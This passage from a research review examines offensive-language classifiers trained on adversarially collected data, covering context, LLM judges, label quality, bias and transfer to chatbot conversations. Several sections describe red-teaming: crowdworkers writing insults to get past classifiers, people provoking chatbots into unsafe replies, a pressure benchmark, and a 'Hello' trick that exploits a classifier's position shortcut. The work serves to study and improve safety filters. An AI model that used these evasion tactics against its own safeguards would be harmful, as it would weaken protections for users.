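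This supports the reconciliation, as does a result from Anuchitanukul and colleagues, who used a Reddit dataset in which annotators had marked the abusive comments that needed context. On the marked comments, the best classifier with context scored 68.1 and the one without scored 56.2. On the full dataset, the difference was only 1.4 points. The marked comments are all abusive, so false alarms were impossible on this test, and a classifier that simply flagged more comments would also have scored higher.

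DiaSafety also shows that a reply-only score can be misleading. People judged all of these replies safe when they read them alone, yet a classifier given only the replies averaged 70.6. It must have used clues that correlate with the label but don't make a reply unsafe, such as medical vocabulary in the advice category. The 2019 score of 59.0 could also reflect such clues.

The fourth-round data falls somewhere between a random sample and DiaSafety. Dinan and colleagues kept a reply if it fooled A0 and A3, whether or not it needed the conversation. A3 still missed half of the held-back attacks from round 3, which had no conversation, so workers could also fool it with the methods they had used before. The data is probably a mixture of replies like the one about the menu and implicit insults that don't depend on the conversation. This would explain why two teams could train similar classifiers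 on it and disagree about whether context helps. Dinan and colleagues could have measured how many replies need the conversation by showing them to people without it, but they don't report doing so.

When people label a message again with its context, the label can change for reasons other than the context. Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined about 8,000 tweets that people had labeled twice, first alone and then with up to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 12% of them, usually from toxic to harmless. One researcher reread every changed case and judged that the context had been necessary in 55%. In 31%, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the two passes, and in 14% the tweet was unclear either way. By this count, context decided the label for only 6% or 7% of the tweets.

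### Language models as judges of replies

Large language models can read a long conversation and follow an instruction about which message to judge, so they don't need special training to use context. Recent tests suggest that context usually helps them, though less than one might expect.

In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested how a relationship's backstory affects the perceived harm of each turn in a conversation. They used GPT-4 to write arguments between friends, relatives and partners, with two versions of each backstory, one making a character look sympathetic and the other making the same character look bad. Crowdworkers read each conversation with a backstory and rated how harmful each turn was to the listener. For example, a mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" may be grieving or controlling, depending on the backstory.

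Three language models then judged the same turns. The table gives their F1 scores for finding the harmful ones.

| Model | Backstory | Turn only | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sympathetic | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | Unsympathetic | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 | Sympathetic | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4 | Unsympathetic | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
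| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sympathetic | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unsympathetic | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

Including the conversation raised every model's score, by between 1 and 9 points. Including the backstory was less reliable. It raised GPT-4o's score slightly, but the unsympathetic version lowered Llama 4's by about 15 points and Gemini's by about 8. The scores are low partly because the people didn't agree closely with one another either.

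Extra information seems to help models most when they don't already have it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether requests to a chatbot were safe. The context they supplied was a short note explaining an unfamiliar word or event, not earlier turns of a conversation. On 194 requests that mentioned things from after July 2024, the notes raised F1 by an average of 6 points. The notes gave no consistent benefit on requests in other languages, whose local references most of the models probably knew already. The models also tended to apply their default definition of safety when the instructions gave a different one. This could make it hard to get a model to apply the 2019 standard, which counts as offensive some remarks that most safety rules would allow.

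Explaining what a comment implies is a harder test. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages read Reddit comments within their threads and record what each toxic comment implied, about whom, and what its writer seemed to believe or want. Language models did better than chance at the same task but still had a lot of room for improvement.

Context can even make a model's mistakes worse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the labels of seven language models with those of crowd raters, using a collection of 1.25 million comments from news sites. All seven models too often treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called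 a friendly recommendation to read an article toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you."

This matters for replies because people who reply usually address someone. Of the harmless comments that started a thread, 23% contained "you" or a similar word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku's labels therefore showed discussions becoming more toxic as they went on, while the raters' labels showed a slight decline. When the researchers also gave Haiku the comment being answered, the false increase among replies grew by about a quarter.

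Those raters had read each comment alone, so some of the disagreement could come from Haiku using context they didn't have. But another comparison points to a real error. Xenos and colleagues had collected labels from people who saw the previous comment. By those labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 3.4 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one, up from 2.5 times when raters saw only the reply. Adding the previous comment had the opposite effect on all seven models, weakening the link they found between toxic comments and toxic replies.

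Haiku made the same mistake about "you" on Reddit, on the social network Gab and in Wikipedia discussions, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, the setting closest to the one Dinan and colleagues had in mind.

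## What could the design not measure?

Workers in the 2019 rounds earned points only for finding offensive messages that the classifier missed, not harmless ones that it flagged. Each new classifier therefore learned from earlier versions' misses but not from their false alarms. The only harmless text that Dinan and colleagues added was friendly small talk, so their test sets measure how often a classifier flags small talk, but not how often it flags a rude-sounding joke that offends nobody.

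Vidgen and colleagues had annotators write both hateful entries that a classifier might miss and harmless ones that it might flag. Their dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The table shows how often each kind fooled the classifier.

| Round | Hateful entries marked harmless | Harmless entries marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% |
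| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the two columns for rounds 1 and 4, but only the version given here matches the number of entries of each kind.) In the first two rounds, false alarms were the easier mistake to provoke, and a search like the 2019 one would have found none of them.

From round 2, the annotators worked from a list of harmless text that tends to confuse classifiers. It included swearing that attacks nobody, replies that quote hate to condemn it, and innocent uses of words that can also name a group, as in "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood." These entries can't simply fill the gap in the 2019 data, because the two projects used different labelling standards. Vidgen and colleagues counted "you are a complete joke and no-one respects you, loser" as not hateful because it attacks an individual, but it is plainly offensive by the 2019 standard.

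Developers can also look for false alarms in real use. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic grouped similar conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, then examined the groups that seemed least worrying. Many of the false alarms were requests for help with resumes or questions about security-related programming. People trying to get insults past a filter would be unlikely to find such errors.

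### What a minimally changed pair teaches

About 15,000 of the entries in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset are perturbations. An annotator made each one by changing an existing entry as little as possible to reverse its label. For example, annotators could negate an attack, which gives harmless sentences such as "Muslims are not a threat to the UK," or change the target from a group of people to something like the local council.

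A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word shows why such pairs help. For each message, one step of training changes the weight of every word in it by an amount proportional to

label − probability

The label is 1 for a hateful message and 0 for a harmless one, and the probability is the classifier's current estimate that the message is hateful. Suppose it gives 80% to the sentence about Muslims both with and without "not." The hateful version raises the weight of each of its words by 0.2 units, and the harmless version lowers the weight of each of its words by 0.8. The weight of "Muslims," which appears in both, therefore falls by 0.6, while the weight of "not," which appears only in the harmless version, falls by 0.8.

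The weights of the shared words stop changing once the two sentences' probabilities of being hateful add up to 100%. The weight of "not" keeps falling as long as the classifier assigns the harmless sentence any probability of being hateful. The classifier can fit both labels only by using the word that separates the sentences. If it were trained on the hateful sentence alone, it would raise the weight of every word in it, including "Muslims." BERT does far more than add up word weights, but it can't tell two messages apart by what they have in common either.

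Results on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences, suggest that searching for errors in both directions helps. After training on the first round, which was 65% hateful and had no perturbations, the classifier was right about 91% of the hateful sentences but only 67% of the harmless ones, which was worse than before on the harmless ones. After two more rounds, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries and many pairs of original and perturbed entries, it was right about 95% and 93%. The pairs may not explain all of the improvement, since the annotators' list of tricks covered some of the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues leave training without the pairs to future work.

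### Small talk on one side, insults on the other

As with the conversational replies, the safe and offensive single messages came from different sources, which differ in more than offensiveness. People in ConvAI2 mostly describe their own hobbies, pets and jobs, while half of the single-turn adversarial messages responded to an assigned topic. A classifier could do fairly well by flagging any message that doesn't sound like ConvAI2. The Wikipedia comments limit this shortcut because they include both safe and offensive examples, but a classifier could learn to treat them separately.

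A3 misses about a third of the adversarial messages, but it would catch nearly all of them if a message's source alone revealed its label. From round 2 on, workers also had to fool a classifier trained on persona chat, so messages that stood out from small talk were probably less likely to enter the collection. A3 may still owe part of its success to style or topic.

A fair test would need harmless messages from the same workers, who would see the same window and topics but write something they considered fine to send. Other people would confirm the labels. For "podcasts," the insult "Your podcast cured my insomnia" might be paired with "Your podcast kept me company through my insomnia." If A3 flagged about 3% of the harmless messages, as it does with small talk, it would be responding to offense, but a rate of 30% would mean it was relying heavily on where the text came from. With nine harmless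 messages for each offensive one, that higher rate would reduce its precision on the adversarial test from 70% to 19%.

Dinan and colleagues don't report a test like this. The closest evidence is in *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a set of tools for checking chatbots. They tested ParlAI's single-message classifier on 500 messages from conversations in which people had goaded chatbots into saying something unsafe. Both the safe and the offensive messages came from these conversations, so a message's source no longer revealed its label. The classifier's precision of 70.4% and recall of 49.3% imply that it caught 107 of 217 offensive messages and flagged 45 of 283 harmless ones (16%).

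For comparison, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a classifier from the 2019 project, which may not have been the same version, flagged 3.9% of the messages people wrote in ConvAI2. The harmless messages from the hostile conversations were also harder to judge, since they probably included awkward questions meant to provoke the chatbot. The false alarm rate on small talk is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere, but the difference could come from harder messages rather than a learned shortcut.

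A classifier can also learn the habits of particular writers. Vidgen and colleagues' models did well in round 2 when the same annotators had written both the training and test entries, but performance dropped substantially when the researchers held some annotators' entries out of training. The researchers then changed their test sets so that about half of the entries came from annotators who had written none of the training data. Dinan and colleagues don't mention separating their workers this way, so A3's scores may be higher than they would be against new attackers.

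### How much the labels can be trusted

Dinan and colleagues report two reviews of each safe message but no such check of the offensive ones, so labeling errors are more likely to be harmless messages labeled offensive than the reverse. A classifier trained on these errors learns to raise false alarms, and when they appear in a test set, those false alarms are scored as correct.

Even careful annotators make some of these mistakes. In the first round of Vidgen and colleagues' project, a second annotator checked every entry. These annotators sent 1,011 entries (about 9% of the total) to experts, who rejected 385 outright (about 3% of the total). Crowdworkers with less training and a point to gain may have made more mistakes.

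If 10 of the 100 offensive test messages from round 3 were really harmless, the 50 that A3 flagged could include anywhere from none to all ten of them. Its recall on the 90 offensive messages would then be between 44% and 56%. Labeling mistakes on this scale would make A3's exact recall uncertain but couldn't erase its lead over S3, which flagged only 8 of the 100.

### The price of an open standard

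Dinan and colleagues collected a broad range of offensive messages because the wording "ok to send in a friendly conversation" was open, and that breadth is useful for a chatbot that talks to strangers. A definition of hate speech would have excluded most bullying, and a list of banned topics would probably not have included eating cats.

The drawback is that nobody can say exactly which messages violate the standard. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) describes a classifier trained to this standard that flagged a chatbot for saying it preferred whiskey to wine. The paper suggests that the classifier may have reacted to talk of alcohol with a stranger who could be underage. That is only a guess. The flag could just as well be an ordinary mistake, and a standard this open makes it hard to tell which.

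People also apply such standards differently. The 2019 paper doesn't report how often its annotators agreed, but later projects suggest what level of agreement to expect. Xu and colleagues' raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.53 when separating offensive messages from safe ones, even though they had a list of categories and had to pass a test. Vidgen and colleagues' trained annotators reached 0.82 in round 2, but only 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two rounds, when more of the hate was subtle. Adversarial collection favors subtle messages, so it probably selects for text that people disagree about.

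Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers about tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The workers answered "yes" 27% of the time when asked whether a tweet offended them, and 43% of the time when asked whether it could offend anyone. The question in the build-it, break-it, fix-it rounds falls somewhere between these two, since workers had to imagine how a stranger would react.

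The crowdworkers probably imagined an American stranger. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues note that the English data in their tools, which includes some of the 2019 standard messages, came largely from crowdworkers in the United States. Xu and colleagues collected their own data only from English-speaking annotators in the United States. They call this viewpoint narrow and Western-centric, and say it won't be enough for other languages and places.

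They also warn that labels based on agreement among several people can miss offense to underrepresented groups. In the 2019 collection, one worker's opinion was enough to label a message offensive, so the data could reflect an unusual sensitivity. But a message labeled safe kept that label if neither of its two reviewers noticed that it would offend people unlike themselves.

### When naming a group becomes a warning sign

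A quarter of the annotated messages from round 1 targeted a protected class, so the retrained classifiers may have learned to treat any mention of such a group as a sign of offense.

This had already happened with comments from Wikipedia discussions, the source of A0's training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man." The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic, so the share of comments with a given word that are toxic is roughly

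9.6% × (frequency in toxic comments / frequency in all comments)

| Word | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Estimated share that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

If a classifier knows only that one of these comments contains the word "gay", it is right to guess that the comment is toxic, but the same guess would wrongly flag a gay man introducing himself. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) describe toxicity classifiers that labelled "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" harmless. According to research reviewed in *SS-BERT* (2021), BERT also gives too much weight to words that name groups and too little to the words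 around them.

The 2019 additions could have made this worse. Suppose a quarter of the offensive messages name a group, and one in 500 of the safe ones does. With nine safe messages for each offensive one, 93% of the messages that name a group would be offensive. The one in 500 is invented, because Dinan and colleagues don't report how often groups come up in their safe messages. A message can also target a group without naming it, so this example only shows how strong the cue could become.

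Dialect can cause a similar problem in messages that mention no group. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used set of tweets, and it wrongly labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. The human labels were part of the problem. When the researchers told crowdworkers which dialect a tweet was in, the share of judgments that it could offend someone fell from 43% to 33%. The 2019 workers judged messages without knowing who had written them, but the paper doesn't report which dialects appear in its data.

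Bias from mentions of groups is fairly easy to reduce but hard to remove. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used words for these groups harmlessly, which reduced the bias with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. Google's Perspective used this method, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that a later version had less bias but still some. In 2025, *Lost in Moderation* still found this bias in the commercial moderation services it audited.

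The 2019 classifiers could plausibly have this bias, but it has not been demonstrated. Xu and colleagues, who used the 2019 data in their own classifiers, encouraged others to study how such classifiers might be biased against demographic groups. Dixon and colleagues tested for this directly by putting the names of different groups into the same sentences, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything," and comparing how often the classifier made mistakes for each group. The same method could be used on the 2019 classifiers.

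## Did the gains carry over to other data and newer models?

Newer networks did far better than A3 on the adversarial test after training on the same kinds of data. The gains carried over less well to conversations from other sources, and a better score on the 2019 test didn't always come with a better score elsewhere.

### The same messages, a different network

Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers on the Wikipedia comments, the standard messages and the adversarial messages. Their networks were of the same general type as BERT and had learned English in a similar way, by guessing hidden words, but from Reddit discussions rather than books and Wikipedia articles. The table gives F1 scores for the offensive class.

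| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Standard messages | Adversarial messages | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 | not tested |
| 2019 multi-turn classifier | 81.2 | 89.0 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Reddit-trained, 128 million parameters | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Reddit-trained, 311 million parameters | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| The same, also trained on chatbot conversations | 83.3 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

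Models trained on the 2019 data could clearly score higher than A3's 67.6. Xu and colleagues think the Reddit training explains the improvement, which is plausible because Reddit is full of informal insults. Size can't explain much of the first 13 points, because the version of BERT used in 2019 has about 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers), nearly as many as the smaller new network. Xu and colleagues list BERT at 218 million, but an earlier version of their paper listed their own networks at exactly twice the sizes given here, so the BERT figure is probably doubled too.

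The comparison isn't entirely fair to A3, because A3 had not trained on the standard messages. The test also consists of messages that had fooled BERT classifiers, which gives an advantage to a network with different weaknesses. On the standard messages, which nobody had selected for fooling BERT, the smaller new classifier beat S3 by only 2.7 points. Those messages are an easier test and leave less room for improvement, but the difference suggests that some of the 13-point gain came from using a network other than BERT.

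Compared with A0, which scored 83.4 on Wikipedia comments, the first two new classifiers did slightly better and the one also trained on chatbot conversations did about as well. Training on adversarial messages therefore does not have to lower the score on Wikipedia comments, as happened with A3. The training settings may have helped, since the command Xu and colleagues published for the last classifier in the table gives the Wikipedia comments three times the weight of each of the other datasets.

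### Large language models with a few examples

Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, tested how few examples a large language model needs. They used two Google models, T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters and PaLM with 62 billion. The simplest method, few-shot prompting, puts up to 12 labeled messages in front of the one to judge. Their main method, **prompt-tuning**, works like this:

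1. Place ten vectors in front of the message, as if they were ten extra words.
2. Have the model estimate whether the message is offensive.
3. Adjust the ten vectors to reduce the cross-entropy loss, leaving the model itself unchanged.

For PaLM, each vector has 8,192 numbers, so training adjusts only 81,920 numbers. Half of the training examples were offensive, so a set of 80 had 40 offensive messages, while A3 had trained on 2,400 from the rounds alone. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three runs and converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

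| Classifier | Standard messages | Adversarial messages | Replies in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2019 score cited | 88 | 67 | 66 |
| PaLM, few-shot | 89 | 67 | 56 |
| PaLM, 80 examples | 87 | 77 | 71 |
| PaLM, 2,000 examples | 95 | 91 | 81 |
| T5 XXL, 80 examples | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| T5 XXL, 2,000 examples | 90 | 91 | 48 |

With 12 examples or fewer, PaLM matched A3 on the adversarial messages, and with 2,000 it did much better. T5 needed more data. After 80 examples, it scored about the same as a classifier that flags every message.

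Mozes and colleagues say that 80 examples were enough for PaLM to beat the best previous results, but they compared it only with the 2019 classifiers. PaLM scored 77 on the adversarial messages, below the 80.4 and 85.9 that Xu and colleagues had already reported. Even with 2,000 examples, it only tied the 311-million-parameter classifier on the standard messages. The clear advantage of the larger models is that they need far less labeled data.

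Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023), another Google project, looked for the training messages behind a prompt-tuned model's mistakes. For each message the model got wrong, the paper compared the change that message would make to the ten vectors with the change each training message would make. It counted the training message with the most similar change as the most influential.

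One model wrongly flagged a remark about a girlfriend who loves to hunt. The most influential training message was "that sounds like bad coffee," which was labeled "offensive." Another training message fondly recalls sleeping with a cousin but was labeled "safe." A few examples can't show how common dubious labels are, but a classifier would have to reproduce those in the test set to score 100.

A classifier can also score well by recognizing a message's source, so the scores of 91 don't show that PaLM and T5 would do as well on messages collected elsewhere.

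### Why replies stayed harder

PaLM scored ten points lower on conversational replies than on single messages, even with 2,000 examples, and T5 scored 43 points lower. Both test sets are 10% offensive, so the balance of offensive and safe text can't explain the gap. Mozes and colleagues take this gap as evidence that problems in conversations are hard to detect, but don't test why.

One likely reason is that the model has to connect the reply with what came before. An insult such as "reading the menu doesnt count" gives a classifier little to learn from unless it makes that connection. The replies were also harder to classify because each one had to fool A3, while the messages from round 1 only had to fool A0. Since the replies were often mild enough to pass as teasing, their labels may be less consistent.

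Length alone seems an unlikely cause. Mozes and colleagues also tested both models on conversations with chatbots, giving them either the last two messages or the last four, and both did better with four. PaLM's score rose from 68 to 70 with 2,000 training examples, and T5's rose from 20 to 44.

These 2023 scores are the latest found for the 2019 test sets, so it is unknown how well models from 2025 and 2026 would do. Recent work often tests what chatbots say. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), one language model plays a user who puts pressure on another model, which plays a companion. A third model judges whether the companion did anything unsafe. The benchmark has 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. It measures how a chatbot behaves under pressure, which a classifier's F1 score on human insults doesn't measure.

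### Conversations with chatbots

The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test comes from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into saying something unsafe. It has 2,598 messages from people and chatbots, of which 944 are offensive.

The 2019 multi-turn classifier had an F1 of 48.3 on this test. A classifier that flags every message would score 53, because 36% of the messages are offensive. On the 2019 tests, flagging everything would score only 18. The 2019 classifier was still more useful, because a chatbot can't hold a conversation if every message counts as offensive. But with an F1 this low, it must have missed many offensive messages, flagged many safe ones, or both.

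The two Reddit-trained classifiers did better, with scores of about 61. The larger one had scored 5.5 points higher than the smaller one on the 2019 adversarial messages, but it did no better on these conversations between people and chatbots.

Training on similar conversations raised the score from 60.7 to 80.8. A version that saw only the message, without the earlier turns, still reached 78.3. Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial nature of the new data mattered most. Their comparison shows that the earlier turns mattered little, but it can't separate the effect of adversarial collection from that of familiarity with chatbot conversations, because the new messages were the only training data from such conversations. A fair test would compare them with messages from people chatting normally with the same bots.

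Some of the improvement could also come from a shortcut. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes another classifier trained on these conversations. The person always spoke first, and the person's messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the chatbot's, so the classifier's ratings came to depend partly on a message's position. Adding "Hello" to the start of a conversation worked around the problem by shifting every message by one turn. The single-message version of Xu and colleagues' classifier wasn't given a message's position, so that shortcut can't explain most of its 78.3. It could still have learned to tell people's writing from a chatbot's.

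Xu and colleagues also tested the classifiers as filters on a working chatbot. The chatbot replied to 180 hostile conversations and changed the subject whenever a classifier flagged the user's message or its own planned reply. Three people judged each reply.

| Filter | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Classifier from the 2019 project | 78.2% |
| Reddit-trained classifier | 87.2% |
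| Classifier also trained on chatbot conversations | 94.4% |

Xu and colleagues found that the 2019 classifier cut the share of unacceptable replies from 45% to 22%. With 180 conversations, the margins of error are between 3 and 7 points. A filter with a mediocre F1 can still be useful because it has two chances to catch a problem, in the user's message and in the reply. The filters also didn't make the chatbot significantly less engaging.

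These results don't show how much the adversarial rounds contributed, because every classifier that Xu and colleagues tested on these chatbot conversations had been trained on the 2019 adversarial messages. Measuring the contribution would require training the same network with and without those messages and testing both versions on the conversations.

### Replies that are unsafe only in context

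The 2019 multi-turn classifier did little better than chance on DiaSafety, in which every reply looks safe on its own. The table gives the macro F1 scores that Sun and colleagues report.

| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.8 |
| Perspective API, given context and reply | 58.3 |
| Detoxify, given context and reply | 59.3 |
| 2019 multi-turn classifier | 59.3 |
| Classifier trained on chatbot conversations | 66.5 |
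| RoBERTa classifiers trained on DiaSafety | 85.7 |

Detoxify is an open-source toxicity classifier for single pieces of text. It cannot distinguish a reply from the message before it, yet it did as well as the 2019 classifier when given the two joined together. Given only the reply, it scored 40.1. Sun and colleagues explain that many of the earlier messages are themselves toxic. A classifier can therefore beat chance by responding to the user's message without detecting what makes the reply unsafe, and the 2019 classifier may have done the same.

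Sun and colleagues suspect that earlier datasets taught classifiers to ignore context, because so many of the unsafe replies in them are recognizable without it. This fits the fourth round, where BERT caught about two thirds of the offensive replies without seeing the conversation. But the 2019 classifier's 59.3 reflects a different task as well as a failure to use context. DiaSafety counts medical advice from a chatbot as unsafe, while the 2019 workers were looking for remarks that would offend a stranger.

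### A randomized test in question answering

Dinan and colleagues didn't report assigning workers at random to the adversarial and standard collections, so differences between the workers could have affected the results. The best evidence on the effect of adversarial collection alone comes from other language tasks.

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned their 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. Everyone worked from the same short Wikipedia passages and earned $0.75 for five questions. Workers in the first two groups got another $0.15 for each question the model answered wrongly, so they could double their pay.

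The researchers also tested their RoBERTa models on data from other projects. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right in some of these tests.

| Test questions | Trained on successful attacks on BERT | Trained on random attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
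| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

The first two rows show that the gain on adversarial questions extended to some questions aimed at a different model. On 11 of the 12 datasets from other sources, RoBERTa trained on successful attacks did worse than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions, by an average of about 7 points. The exception was DROP, whose writers could submit only questions that a model had answered wrongly.

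Training on random attempts instead cut the average loss on the same 11 datasets to under 3 points. Keeping only the successes skews the data away from what the model already does well. In held-out samples, questions beginning with "when" made up 13% of ordinary questions but only 4% of successful attacks, probably because BERT was good at dates. Profanity disappeared from the 2019 messages in much the same way.

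In one respect, the 2019 approach suits moderation better than question answering, because people often try to get insults past a filter but rarely try to trick a question-answering program. If many people try to evade a classifier, worse performance on ordinary text may be worth accepting.

### What more rounds can add

More rounds might change the result. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds, after which the model trained on sentences written to fool a regularly retrained target labeled 84.4% of the experts' 979 test sentences correctly. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. People labeled 93.2% correctly. The adversarial sentences also helped a different network, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with them and 83.1% with standard data, so the workers had found more than weaknesses specific to one model.

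The advantage of adversarial data appeared only on the study's ten paragraphs. After twenty rounds, models trained on adversarial and standard data had about the same accuracy on two established tests with other texts, and neither kind was clearly better than the model from before the first round.

Wallace and colleagues' data also covered the ten paragraphs much more densely than the 2019 data covered offensive language. They collected nearly 700 checked sentences per paragraph from the workers who faced the retrained model. The three single-message rounds produced 3,000 offensive messages, and the list of suggested topics alone had 1,365 entries. If half of those messages had a topic, that is about one message per topic. Many more rounds might help an offensive language classifier too, but the results from ten paragraphs can't be used to estimate how many it would need.
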